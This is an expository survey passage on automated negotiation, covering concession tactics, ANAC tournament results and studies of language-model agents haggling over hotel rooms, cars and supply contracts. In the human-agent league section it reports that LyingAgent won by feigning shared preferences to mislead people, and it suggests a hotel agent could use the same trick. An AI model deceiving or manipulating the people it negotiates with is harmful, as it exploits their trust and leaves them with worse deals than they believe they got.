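Whatever the hotel does, the traveller gets a better price by conceding later, and the same is true for the hotel. If both concede late, they lose only time, since they still reach the $160 they could have agreed on almost immediately. But this result assumes that neither side is harmed by waiting and that both agents will reach their limits by the same deadline. A traveller who concedes steadily but has half as much time as a steadily conceding hotel pays $180. Two very firm agents also make nearly all their concessions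 in the last moments, when one slow reply can mean no deal.

Resource-dependent tactics base offers on a resource other than time that can run short. In one version, Faratin and colleagues treat the number of sellers in the talks, n, as the resource and set α = k + (1 − k)e^(−n). With k at 0, the traveller's agent would bid $137 with one hotel to talk to, $114 with two and $101 with five. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the formula lets an agent bargain harder when it has more sellers to choose from.

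Imitative tactics respond to the other side's concessions. If the hotel cuts its price from $220 to $209, an agent that copies the percentage raises a $100 bid to about $105, while one that copies the dollar amount raises it to $111. Imitation keeps an agent from conceding to an opponent that doesn't concede. One version adds a small random change to keep two imitators from getting stuck.

An agent can also mix tactics by averaging their bids. If a time-based tactic gives $140, imitation gives $120, and the agent weights the time-based tactic three times as heavily, it bids $135. It can change the weights during the talks, for instance by imitating early on and switching to the time-based tactic as the deadline approaches.

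### Choosing which deal to offer

When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent needs more than a concession curve. Designers usually build the agent from a bidding rule that sets how good a deal to demand, an opponent model that helps choose among deals of that quality, and an acceptance rule.

The earlier hotel example shows what the opponent model contributes. Free cancellation was worth more to the traveller than it cost the hotel, while late checkout was worth less. If the bidding rule currently demands a gain of $40 for her, her agent could propose any of these deals:

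| Deal | Traveller's gain | Hotel's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Room only, $160 | $40 | $40 |
| With free cancellation, $190 | $40 | $60 |
| With late checkout, $165 | $40 | $30 |
| With both, $195 | $40 | $50 |

The second deal is no worse for her than the others and is the one the hotel is most likely to accept. Her agent can find that deal only if it has some idea of what the hotel cares about, which it has to infer from the hotel's offers.

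The simplest way to estimate an opponent's preferences is to count how often each option appears in its offers. If nine of the hotel's first ten offers specify an 11:00 checkout while its cancellation terms keep changing, an agent using a frequency model infers that the hotel prefers 11:00 and cares more about checkout than cancellation. A Bayesian agent instead starts with several hypotheses and updates their probabilities after each offer. Suppose it begins with even odds that the hotel minds late checkout. It assumes that the hotel would include late checkout in a tenth of its offers if it minds and in half if it doesn't. After three offers without late checkout, the probability that the hotel minds is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.5³), or 85%.

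That answer is only as accurate as the assumed tenth and half. Counting needs fewer assumptions, but if an opponent repeats one offer fifty times, the count rises by fifty even though the repeats add almost no evidence. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, cites an earlier comparison in which frequency models, which rely on counting, did better than Bayesian ones, and reports that most entrants in the competition's main league now use frequency models.

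The standard rule is to accept an offer when it is at least as good as the one the agent is about to make. Some agents also estimate whether a better offer is likely to come. Refusing every offer below a fixed minimum is riskier. ValueModelAgent, a finalist in the 2011 competition, never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one electricity scenario, the deal Nash's theory selects gave the two sides an average of about 0.69, and ValueModelAgent scored 0.04 because it hardly ever reached agreement.

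### Why a stubborn agent won in 2011

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of a single competition. In 2011, eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a negotiation scenario. The scenarios included buying a laptop, choosing groceries for a shared household and reducing a large customer's electricity use. In each negotiation, two agents took turns making offers for up to three minutes, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Both knew the issues and the possible values for each, but each agent had a private utility function, a weighted sum of its scores for the issues.

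In half of the final scenarios, deals also lost value over time. The score was U × d^t, where U is the value of the deal, d is a discount factor and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. In the laptop scenario, d was 0.424, so a deal at the deadline was worth 42% of the same deal at the start.

Every agent met every other agent in every scenario and played both roles. The eight with the highest average scores went on to a final with new scenarios. The researchers later repeated the final 30 times to reduce the effect of chance. HardHeaded came first with an average score of 0.749, followed by Gahboninho at 0.740 and IAMhaggler2011 at 0.686.

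The three used very different methods. HardHeaded followed a concession curve fixed in advance, and used a frequency model only to choose among deals that were equally good for it. Gahboninho made small early concessions to test whether its opponent was adapting to it. It then gave up almost nothing to opponents that adapted and more to those that did not. IAMhaggler2011 predicted the opponent's future offers with a statistical technique called Gaussian process regression, and planned its concessions around them. It did best in the two scenarios where delay reduced the value of a deal most.

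The most adaptive agents did not necessarily win. To find out why, Baarslag and colleagues ran the finalists against two simple opponents, one that conceded steadily and one that never conceded, and measured how far each finalist moved from its own favourite deal towards the opponent's.

| Agent | Movement against a steady conceder | Movement against an opponent that never moved |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 4% | 62% |
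| Gahboninho | 22% | 91% |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 42% | 99% |

Against the steady conceder, the agents that conceded least scored highest, and concession explained 86% of the variation in scores. Against the immovable opponent, conceding helped slightly but explained only 20% of the variation, because the result depended mainly on whether an agent accepted a bad deal before time ran out. HardHeaded did well against opponents that adapted to it. Against IAMhaggler2011, for example, it averaged 0.913 to its opponent's 0.611.

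A strategy that relies on others to give way may stop working once they copy it. Tournament scores don't show whether this would happen, so the researchers used empirical game theory. They started with every possible mix of the eight finalists' strategies among eight players. From each one, they let one player switch to whichever strategy would raise its score most, and repeated this until no player could gain by switching or the switches repeated in a cycle.

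Thirty-seven percent of the starting mixes ended with seven players using Gahboninho and one using a milder agent called Nice Tit-for-Tat. The other 63% led to a repeating cycle in which the players using HardHeaded scored highest. The problem with copying is clearer in the electricity scenario, where HardHeaded scored zero against itself. The only stable mix there was seven players using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded, and the player using HardHeaded scored highest.

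If shopping resembled that scenario, stubbornness would benefit one side only while the other was flexible. The tournament does not show whether the consumer's or the vendor's agent would be the stubborn one, because its agents swapped roles. A hotel chain that sets one policy for a million bookings seems better placed to commit to stubbornness than a traveller who needs a room, though this is an inference rather than a result of the competition.

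The winning margin also came from a few difficult cases. HardHeaded had the top score in only three of the eight scenarios. In six of the eight, even the worst agent got at least 80% of the best agent's score, so a traveller with an easy purchase might hardly notice which agent she had. The organisers later added outside options in 2012 and negotiations among more than two parties in 2015. Reviewing the first six years, Baarslag and colleagues concluded that no strategy was best in every scenario and that opponents exploited agents that were too nice.

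### Memory, and a simple strategy that does without it

In most early competitions, agents kept no data between negotiations. The organisers of the 2022 league let agents save data and told them which opponent they were facing. Nineteen agents took part, and each negotiated with every other agent 50 times in a row, with a newly generated scenario and a 60-second limit each time. A vendor agent would be in a similar position if it negotiated with the same brand of consumer agent thousands of times.

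Eleven of the nineteen agents used their memory. DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner, kept a list of acceptable deals for each opponent and lengthened it if earlier results had been poor. Another agent made no concessions in its first few meetings with an opponent and conceded only if that failed. When Renting reran the league with one agent repaired, agents that learned took the top four places. The published scores average 0.67 for the agents that learned and 0.62 for the others.

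Part of that gap may reflect better design rather than memory, so Renting also ran the league with the agents' memories wiped after every negotiation. DreamTeam109Agent fell from third to seventeenth, which suggests that it depended on what it remembered. But ChargingBoul, which won the rerun with its memory, also won without it, and SmartAgent rose from last to eighth. Memory helped some agents, but adding it did not reliably make an agent better.

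MiCRO, one of the agents without memory, also has no opponent model. It lists all deals from best to worst for itself. It proposes the next deal on its list whenever the opponent proposes something new, and otherwise repeats one of its own earlier proposals. It accepts any offer at least as good as its own next proposal. If the traveller started at $100 and the hotel at $220, and both used MiCRO with prices in $10 steps, they would agree on $160.

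MiCRO came only tenth in the rerun, with an average of 0.640, but it came first in Renting's analysis of which agents people would choose to represent them. Renting imagined two principals who each choose one of the nineteen agents, and looked for pairs of choices that neither would want to change. If neither principal chooses at random, there are only two such pairs: MiCRO against MiCRO, which gives each side 0.820, and SuperAgent against SuperAgent, which gives each 0.767. The result shows that a simple rule can compete with good agents, but it doesn't show that memory is useless among them, because SuperAgent learns.

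The two rankings differ because they assume different opponents. An average score treats all nineteen agents as equally likely opponents, including weak ones that principals choosing carefully would soon drop because others can exploit them. The second test is therefore more relevant to an established market, where companies can compare products. But it assumes that everyone chooses perfectly from a fixed list, and the gain from switching agents can be small. ChargingBoul scored 0.809 against itself, and a principal facing it would have gained only 0.013 by switching to MiCRO.

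An agent's average score also depended on which opponents it faced. Renting recalculated the results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the nineteen agents. ChargingBoul won about two-thirds of the groups that included it, but every agent won at least some, including the one that came last overall. Renting considered several other ranking methods, including the Elo system used in chess, and found none convincing. A company that advertises the "best" negotiating agent should therefore have to say which opponents the agent faced.

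It should also have to specify what it measured. AgentFish reached agreement in 99.7% of its negotiations, the highest rate, but averaged only 0.590 for itself while its opponents averaged 0.911. ChargingBoul failed to agree in 11% of its negotiations and still did much better for its own side. If a booking service judged consumer agents by completed bookings, it would choose AgentFish, and the hotels would get better terms than the consumers.

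Some of MiCRO's success may come from the scenarios. Its small matching steps work well when both sides' preferences are roughly symmetrical, and critics had already shown that this was true of many scenarios from 2012 and 2013. The random scenarios of 2022 were less symmetrical, but in about a third of them two MiCRO agents would still have reached exactly the deal with the highest combined score. Nobody knows whether real purchases would suit MiCRO as well as these scenarios do.

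### Later leagues

*ANAC Competition*, a page from NegMAS, the open-source negotiation platform that now hosts the main league, lists the winners up to 2025. In 2023, Renting's own ExploitAgent came first for individual results and a version of MiCRO came second, so MiCRO's tenth place the year before seems weaker evidence that the strategy is poor.

In 2024 the organisers gave agents the opponent's utility function but not its reservation price. In the hotel example, the traveller's agent would know exactly how the hotel values cancellation and checkout, but not how low it will go. Shochan won both the prize for its own results and the prize for reaching deals close to the one Nash's theory selects, so an agent can do well for itself and still reach fair deals when preferences are public.

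The 2025 league had agents negotiate several deals at once, which is closer to what a consumer agent would do when it contacts several hotels or books a flight and a room together. Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place. But a list of winners cannot show which tactics caused their success, and the rules changed too much between years for scores to measure progress.

### Bargaining with people who can be misled

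In the competition's human-agent league, agents could send people messages and emotional expressions as well as structured offers, and people replied with prepared sentences, emojis and statements about their preferences. In the first league, in 2017, each agent bargained with about 25 people recruited online. They had ten minutes to divide four kinds of items.

Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* that an entry called LyingAgent scored highest. It pretended to want the same things as the person, then "gave up" items it hardly valued in return for items it wanted. People often thought they were getting a fair deal when the split was closer to 70–30. A hotel's agent could use the same tactic by describing free cancellation as a costly favour and asking for $30 more in return.

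People rated two other agents lower when those agents took a larger share. LyingAgent's ratings did not fall in this way, presumably because people did not notice what they had lost. The runner-up on points relied on aggressive messages and displays of anger, and people liked it less the more messages it sent. Each agent negotiated with few people, so these correlations are only suggestive, but LyingAgent's lead over a plain, friendly agent supplied by the organisers was statistically significant.

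The 2018 league tested whether such tactics would backfire over repeated meetings by having each person negotiate three times in a row with the same agent. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents with bigger leads were generally less liked, except when the two sides had found few joint gains. People may not realise they are losing then, or may mind less when there is no larger total to share.

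The winner, Equalist, offered the person a very good deal in the first negotiation, asked for one in return in the second and bargained hard in the third. Its score rose from 24.5 points in the first to 36.1 in the second, and its total of about 90 was well above the average of 77. Mell and colleagues suggest that this strategy worked because people understood that they owed a favour but had trouble judging its size.

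A loyalty programme could fool a traveller in the same way, with a cheap first stay followed by an expensive second one. A consumer agent that kept records would be harder to fool because it could add up the value of both deals. It would still need to detect false statements about preferences, which the main league's agents never encountered in verbal form.

### What transfers to shopping

The tournaments' strongest lessons are about the structure of bargaining. An agent that concedes early to a firm opponent gets a worse deal, two firm agents miss deals they could have made, and an agent can often make the other side better off without making its own side worse off. These lessons don't depend on the agents being student programs from 2011, so they should also hold for agents that bargain over hotel rooms. The rankings are much less likely to carry over, because the organisers removed several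 difficulties that a real consumer agent would face.

One difference is the deadline, which tournament agents know exactly and which is the same for both sides. The formula for α cannot be computed without this deadline, T. A traveller bargaining with a hotel may be able to come back tomorrow, and the hotel may be happy to leave her request open, so an agent that waits for the hotel's last-minute concession could wait until the rooms are gone.

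The tournaments also give both sides a full list of possible deals, covering every issue and every value, and nobody can add a resort fee after the price is settled. MiCRO depends heavily on such a list. If the traveller's agent moved in steps of $10 and the hotel's in steps of $5, they would meet at $180 instead of $160, and a hotel that moved a cent at a time would get an even higher price. A marketplace could prevent this by fixing the size of the steps. In open conversation, the agent would need to respond to how much the hotel concedes, not just to whether it concedes.

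Tournament organisers also give agents their users' exact preferences, except in a few years when the organisers made these uncertain. Suppose the traveller's agent values late checkout at $30 when it is worth only $5 to her. It would count a room with both extras at $220 as a gain of $40 when she would gain only $15, and a better opponent model would not correct the error.

Speed is another difference. In three minutes, the agents of 2011 could exchange tens of thousands of offers, and sometimes millions, which let several finalists find good deals by random search, without modeling what the opponent wanted. An agent that negotiates in sentences, or pays for every message, might get ten offers from a hotel. Ten offers give a frequency model little data, so asking directly about cancellation terms may be more useful, provided the answer is true.

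## Language-model agents in simulated purchases

A price limit written in a prompt is not binding, so experiments with language models have to test whether an agent keeps to its limits as well as how good a price it gets. Cheap and older models often break their limits. The better models of 2026 seldom do, but they still concede a good deal of money to the other side.

### Haggling over cars, electronics and houses

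The experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues is the closest to ordinary shopping. They collected list prices for 100 products (cars, electronic devices and homes) and used 50 of them in the tests. Nine models played both buyer and seller in every combination, including against themselves. Five came from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3), and two were small open models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters). Each pair bargained over each product five times, with a different buyer budget each time, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Negotiations that reached 30 rounds without a decision counted as failures.

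The budgets ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost. For a hotel room with a list price of $220 and a cost of $120, the five budgets would be $264, $220, $170, $120 and $96. At $96, no deal is possible unless the buyer goes over budget or the seller sells below cost, so the right move is to walk away.

The model o3 won the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave away the least as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was weakest in both roles. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 was the most profitable seller overall, making 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

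To measure how much a weak agent costs its principal, Zhu and colleagues used negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as a baseline, then replaced one agent with a weaker model.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from list price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
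| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The baseline discount lowers the price of a room listed at $220 to about $207. A GPT-3.5 buyer would pay $213, and a GPT-3.5 seller would sell the room for $182.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in the wider results too. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Among six Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices in both roles. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who rely on small models on their phones while large merchants rent powerful ones.

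The payment figures are less reliable than the discounts. The average payment is about $1.4 million, so it depends mostly on home prices. A 1% change in the price of a $5 million house is $50,000, nearly twice the list price of the Toyota Camry in the same data set. The comparison also covers only the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal, and it gives no margins of error. A gap of 1 or 2% could come from a few houses. Because the table counts only completed deals, it leaves out any sale that a weak agent failed to close.

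The last column probably understates sellers' losses. Zhu and colleagues write that weak sellers "earn" 7 to 14% less, but they measured the price paid, before costs. They did not have real costs, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate them. Its estimate for the Camry is exactly 80% of the list price, which looks like a rule of thumb. If every product cost the seller 80% of list, a DeepSeek-R1 seller giving the baseline discount would keep 13.9% of the list price as profit, while a GPT-3.5 seller would keep 2.6%, or about 80% less profit. Even in the mildest case in the table, Qwen2.5-14B, profit would be 37% lower.

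### Broken budgets, overpayment and talks that never end

Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and Qwen2.5-14B in 4.8%. The other six models did so in 0.4% to 3.0%. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the list price, so the rates at the three tighter budgets must be higher than these averages, at about one negotiation in five for Qwen2.5-7B. Buyers with the least to spend are therefore the most exposed. Better bargainers were not always better at staying within budget, since o3 exceeded it in 2.7% of negotiations and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%.

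Some sellers also agreed to prices below cost, most often when the buyer's budget was too low for any sensible deal. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 7.9% of all its negotiations and in almost 18.5% at the lowest budget. The better models stayed under 1%, and o4-mini sold at a loss only in some negotiations at the lowest budget.

When given a large budget, some buyer agents paid more than the list price. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues read, this often began with the seller asking early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer told it, the seller quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer accepted. In the hotel example, an agent with $264 to spend might reveal its budget, be quoted $250 and accept, even though the website price is $220. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than the list price, while the other four did to some degree.

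Zhu and colleagues' summary of the buyer's prompt includes an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The full prompt in their appendix omits that instruction and tells the agent to say it cannot afford an offer that is over budget. If they ran the appendix version, some of the leaks reflect a gap in the instructions. The result still matters to ordinary users, who leave such gaps too, but it may be weaker evidence of whether these models can keep a secret.

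In other negotiations, the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. Weak buyer models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B. This matters little in a single chat, but it could make an agent that has to book a room by six o'clock miss the deadline.

The last problem Zhu and colleagues describe is early settlement. Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest discounts across budget levels differed by nearly 9 percentage points. They conclude that agents stop pushing for a lower price once the price is within budget. That may well be right, but part of the gap is arithmetic. A Camry buyer whose budget is halfway between cost and list price can only close at 10% off or better, however little it bargains. A fairer test would compare a budget equal to the list price with one 20% above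 it, since an agent that stays within budget could pay full price under either. For now, a user has good reason to tell an agent the most they would pay for the item, but not their bank balance.

### A harder contract with a known best answer

Real products have no agreed correct price, so it is hard to say how far the agents fell short. Liang and Xu avoided this difficulty by using a problem that theorists had already solved. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer will sell it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The study covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models, with a strong, a middling and a weak one from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

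In equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds in the main experiment. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, not counting the cost of delay. The strongest models captured more of it than the weakest (98.9% versus 91.0%) but took longer.

The gap in reliability was much larger. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract it should have expected to lose money on, despite instructions to refuse. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Nearly all the bad contracts came from GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. Neither model reasons step by step before it answers. Google's weak model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does, and its rate was 2.9%. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also the oldest models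 in the study, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

In about four-fifths of these contracts, the losing party was the buyer, who had paid more than the goods would bring in. The buyer has the harder task because it must estimate the value of an uncertain quantity of sales, while the seller only has to compare a payment with its costs. A consumer agent's task is as easy as the seller's when it checks a room price against $200, but closer to the buyer's when it weighs a package of flights, transfers and cancellation terms.

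The buyer's share of the surplus depended heavily on which company had made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The table gives the buyer's share for every pairing of the three strongest models.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
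| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max is a very weak seller, whoever is buying. Liang and Xu rate Gemini-3-Pro the strongest in mixed pairings because it took 67% on average as a buyer. But half of its opponents were Qwen3-Max sellers, which Qwen3-Max itself never faced in mixed pairings. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got at least as much as Gemini did against each of the three sellers. Qwen3-Max seems to be the best buyer and the worst seller of the three models, so a single ranking of "negotiating ability" would mislead a company that needs an agent for only one side.

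The table also qualifies the finding that the seller's model matters far more than the buyer's. Here, the seller's model matters only somewhat more, since changing it moves the buyer's share by 25 to 32 points and changing the buyer's moves it by 18 to 25. The larger difference for consumer products may be partly due to the public list price, which gives weak and strong buyers the same starting point.

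Among one company's models, the more capable model got better deals as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better by holding out slightly longer, much as the stubborn agents did in the tournaments.

Conversation made little difference overall. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the surplus captured from 95.4% to 92.8%. Each company's general tendency persisted, but the split changed noticeably for a few models. Buyers running on GPT-5-mini, for example, got 42% of the surplus when they could talk and 51% when they could not.

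### Do language models bargain as Rubinstein predicted?

In Rubinstein's model, each side's share of the surplus depends only on the two sides' patience, regardless of how large the surplus is. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a now very old Google model. They told both agents the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The cost was always $1,000, and the value varied from $1,000 to $2,900. The seller made the first offer. When the buyer's value was about $2,000 or more, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts.

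Deng and colleagues then used that share to infer the agents' discount factor. If both sides have the same discount factor δ, the opener should get 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. When the prompts described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, the seller got about 78%, which implies a δ of 0.28. When the prompts described them as patient, the seller got 63%, which implies a δ of 0.59.

These values of δ are the seller's shares in another form. They are not real measures of patience, since no traveller is in enough of a hurry to have a δ of 0.28. The test does show that a sentence about being busy changes the price in the predicted direction. It also shows that information can cancel the opener's advantage. When only the buyer knew the other side's figure, two busy agents settled near the midpoint.

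In a separate set of 1,000 conversations, the agents knew only their own limits. They traded 92% of the time when a deal could benefit both sides and captured 93% of the possible gains. This exceeds the 84% maximum under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem in the earlier hotel example, but that maximum applies only to agents who shade their offers as far as is profitable. The Gemini agents had trouble with limits too. In early trials they treated the minimum price as a target, and Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the prompt that it was absolute.

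Liang and Xu tested patience more directly, by giving each agent both sides' discount factors. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller (0.4 against 0.9), theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40% in the language models' negotiations. With the discount factors reversed, the predicted share was 91% and the actual share was 71%. The reversal therefore changed the buyer's share by about 31 points, instead of the predicted 78. With all nine models, the split was closer to even than theory predicted. This would help a traveller in a hurry, who would keep $32 of an $80 surplus instead of $10. The benefit may not last, because a hotel chain has good reason to look for a vendor agent without this tendency.

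Patience is also easy to overrate as an explanation. Liang and Xu's main factors, which don't include the company that made the model, together explain only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. In their analysis, patience accounts for 90% of that 15%.

The same study has evidence on Schelling's idea that a principal might send an agent with different preferences from its own. A principal with a true discount factor of 0.9 gave its agent a figure of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and the other side was told the same number. Sellers did best when their agents were given the true figure. Five of the nine models did better as buyers when told to be less patient than their principals were, the opposite of what Rubinstein's formula would suggest. When the true figure was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers by overstating it. A user could therefore gain by adjusting the discount factor given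 to an agent, but would have to test the particular model to know whether to raise or lower it.

### Rival sellers and awkward markets

According to the theory, a traveller gains more from having a second hotel to bargain with than from a cleverer agent, but language models have so far made poor use of such alternatives. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested five models on 111 bargaining tasks, including vacation rentals, used cars and home renovations. Some tasks had one buyer and one seller, and others had several buyers or sellers. Each side had a private reservation price, and each negotiation had up to 20 rounds.

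Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 reached a deal in every task. Among the open models, Qwen3-14B reached a deal in 79% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B in 51%. Over 40% of their failed negotiations ended with the two sides no more than five dollars apart, so one more small concession would have closed the deal.

Every model scored lower as a buyer than as a seller. The buyer's score combines a bonus for closing, a bonus for closing quickly and the buyer's share of the surplus. GPT-5.2's score implies that its buyers got a little under 30% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 sellers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models' training data includes more about how to sell than how to buy. Alibaba's models in the supply-chain study tended to do better as buyers, so the buyer's disadvantage can't apply to all language models. The scenarios themselves may favour sellers, for instance through the starting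 price.

In *AgenticPay*, a single buyer's score was lower with several sellers than with one for all five models. The drop was slight for the three best models (from 58.5 to 57.9 for GPT-5.2) and large for Qwen3-14B (from 47.4 to 35.7). The small drops mean little, because each model attempted each task only once and the tasks also differed in other ways, but the scores show no sign of the gain that theory predicts. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports a similar weakness on the selling side, where leading models focus on the current bid and fail to find out what other buyers would pay. A consumer agent may need an explicit instruction, or a program around it, to collect quotes from several hotels before it bargains with any of them.

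Liu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 different personalities. Their overall score is close to 100 for an even split and about 45 when one side takes everything. A "busy professional" buyer facing an aggressive seller scored 44.1, while a budget-conscious buyer facing the same seller scored 92.7. These are single runs, but they fit the finding that a prompt about being busy costs the buyer money, and people might well describe themselves to an agent that way.

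*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine kinds of market, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. As expected, buyers closed fewer deals and got worse results against a monopolist. The seller's opening price also influenced them, and they ended up paying $5 to $15 more for a camera when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. GPT-4o-mini sometimes lowered its offers as a buyer instead of raising them. In one negotiation it offered $480, then $475, then $450, before closing at $480, which shows the seller that the lower offers were not serious.

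To decide what counts as a good result, Oh and colleagues asked 180 people to judge which negotiation in each pair the buyer had handled better. Profit alone predicted their choices less well than a score that also counted how far the buyer had moved the seller and whether it had got the item it wanted. Getting the right item had the largest weight. Most of the other experiments here measure only price, so an agent that saved $40 by booking the wrong sort of room would look good in them.

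Oh and colleagues then gave the agents this scoring formula as feedback. GPT-4o's score for single products rose from 1.13 to 1.66 out of a possible 3, and the share of deals Gemini-1.5-Flash closed rose from 63% to nearly all. The agents began to estimate the seller's cost instead of relying on vague tactics such as feigning disinterest. Some of the improvement must come from knowing how they would be scored. Still, agents told only to get the lowest price evidently don't bargain as well as they can. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a way to retrain open models for bargaining, first on selected simulated negotiations and then by trial and error with rule-based rewards.

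### What better models still get wrong

In all these experiments a language model faces another language model, so a model may score well only because its opponent concedes easily. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, replaced the opponent with a program. The program sets prices by a fixed formula with some randomness, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. Since the researchers know the formula, they can calculate how well an ideal bargainer would do against the program. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on the same 1,800 negotiations.

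Crude failures had almost disappeared. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, included as a weak reference, closed at least 95% of the worthwhile deals. When no worthwhile deal existed, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. A few recent models still made improper moves, such as an offer beyond their own limit, in up to 2.1% of negotiations. Such moves are rare, but a booking service with a million customers would still want a simple check in its code to catch them.

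GPT-4o-mini's results show that an agent's ability to keep to a limit can depend on how much arithmetic is involved. The model never agreed to a price beyond its limit in *TERMS-Bench*, and it had the best record on budgets in the consumer-product experiment. Yet more than a third of its supply-chain contracts left one side with a loss. It could compare a price with a stated maximum but often could not work out what a contract was worth. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues added resale values and shipping costs, about a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money. An agent that has passed a test with a simple price limit may therefore still fail on a complicated package.

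The share of the surplus is where the better models remain weak and differ most.

| Agent | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 100% | 52% |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 100% | 39% |
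| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 19% |

The ideal bargainer would win about 91% of the surplus. In the traveller's case, that is $73 of the $80, compared with $55 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $42 for Doubao, which closed more deals than any other model. Newer versions are not reliably better. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor. Models released since the spring of 2026 may have narrowed the gap with the ideal bargainer.

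Friendly or threatening words account for part of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents whose messages honestly hinted at how tough they were with opponents whose messages revealed little. All 13 models did worse with the hints, by between 1 and 6 points of surplus, although hints should help, or at worst make no difference, because an agent can ignore them. The models conceded too much to a warm opponent and reacted badly to pressure. The effect shrank when the researchers used real Amazon products with a public reference price, presumably because the price gave the agents a more reliable guide than tone.

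The models were also poor at using probabilities. At each round, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability that it was facing each kind of opponent, which is more than any real agent could know. This closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the ideal. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and attitude closed the whole gap. A strong model can thus bargain very well once it knows the other side's private information, and a vendor agent that learns the traveller's $200 limit should have no trouble using it.

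## A tournament of written instructions: warmth, dominance and preparation

Most of the experiments so far compare different models under instructions that researchers wrote. The MIT AI Negotiation Competition, held online in February 2025, instead compared instructions that entrants wrote for the same model. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that accepted so many loss-making supply contracts. A traveller can also choose her agent's instructions, though she can't retrain the model.

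Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that friendly agents earned more, mainly because they closed more deals. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in June 2026.

### One model, 197 sets of instructions

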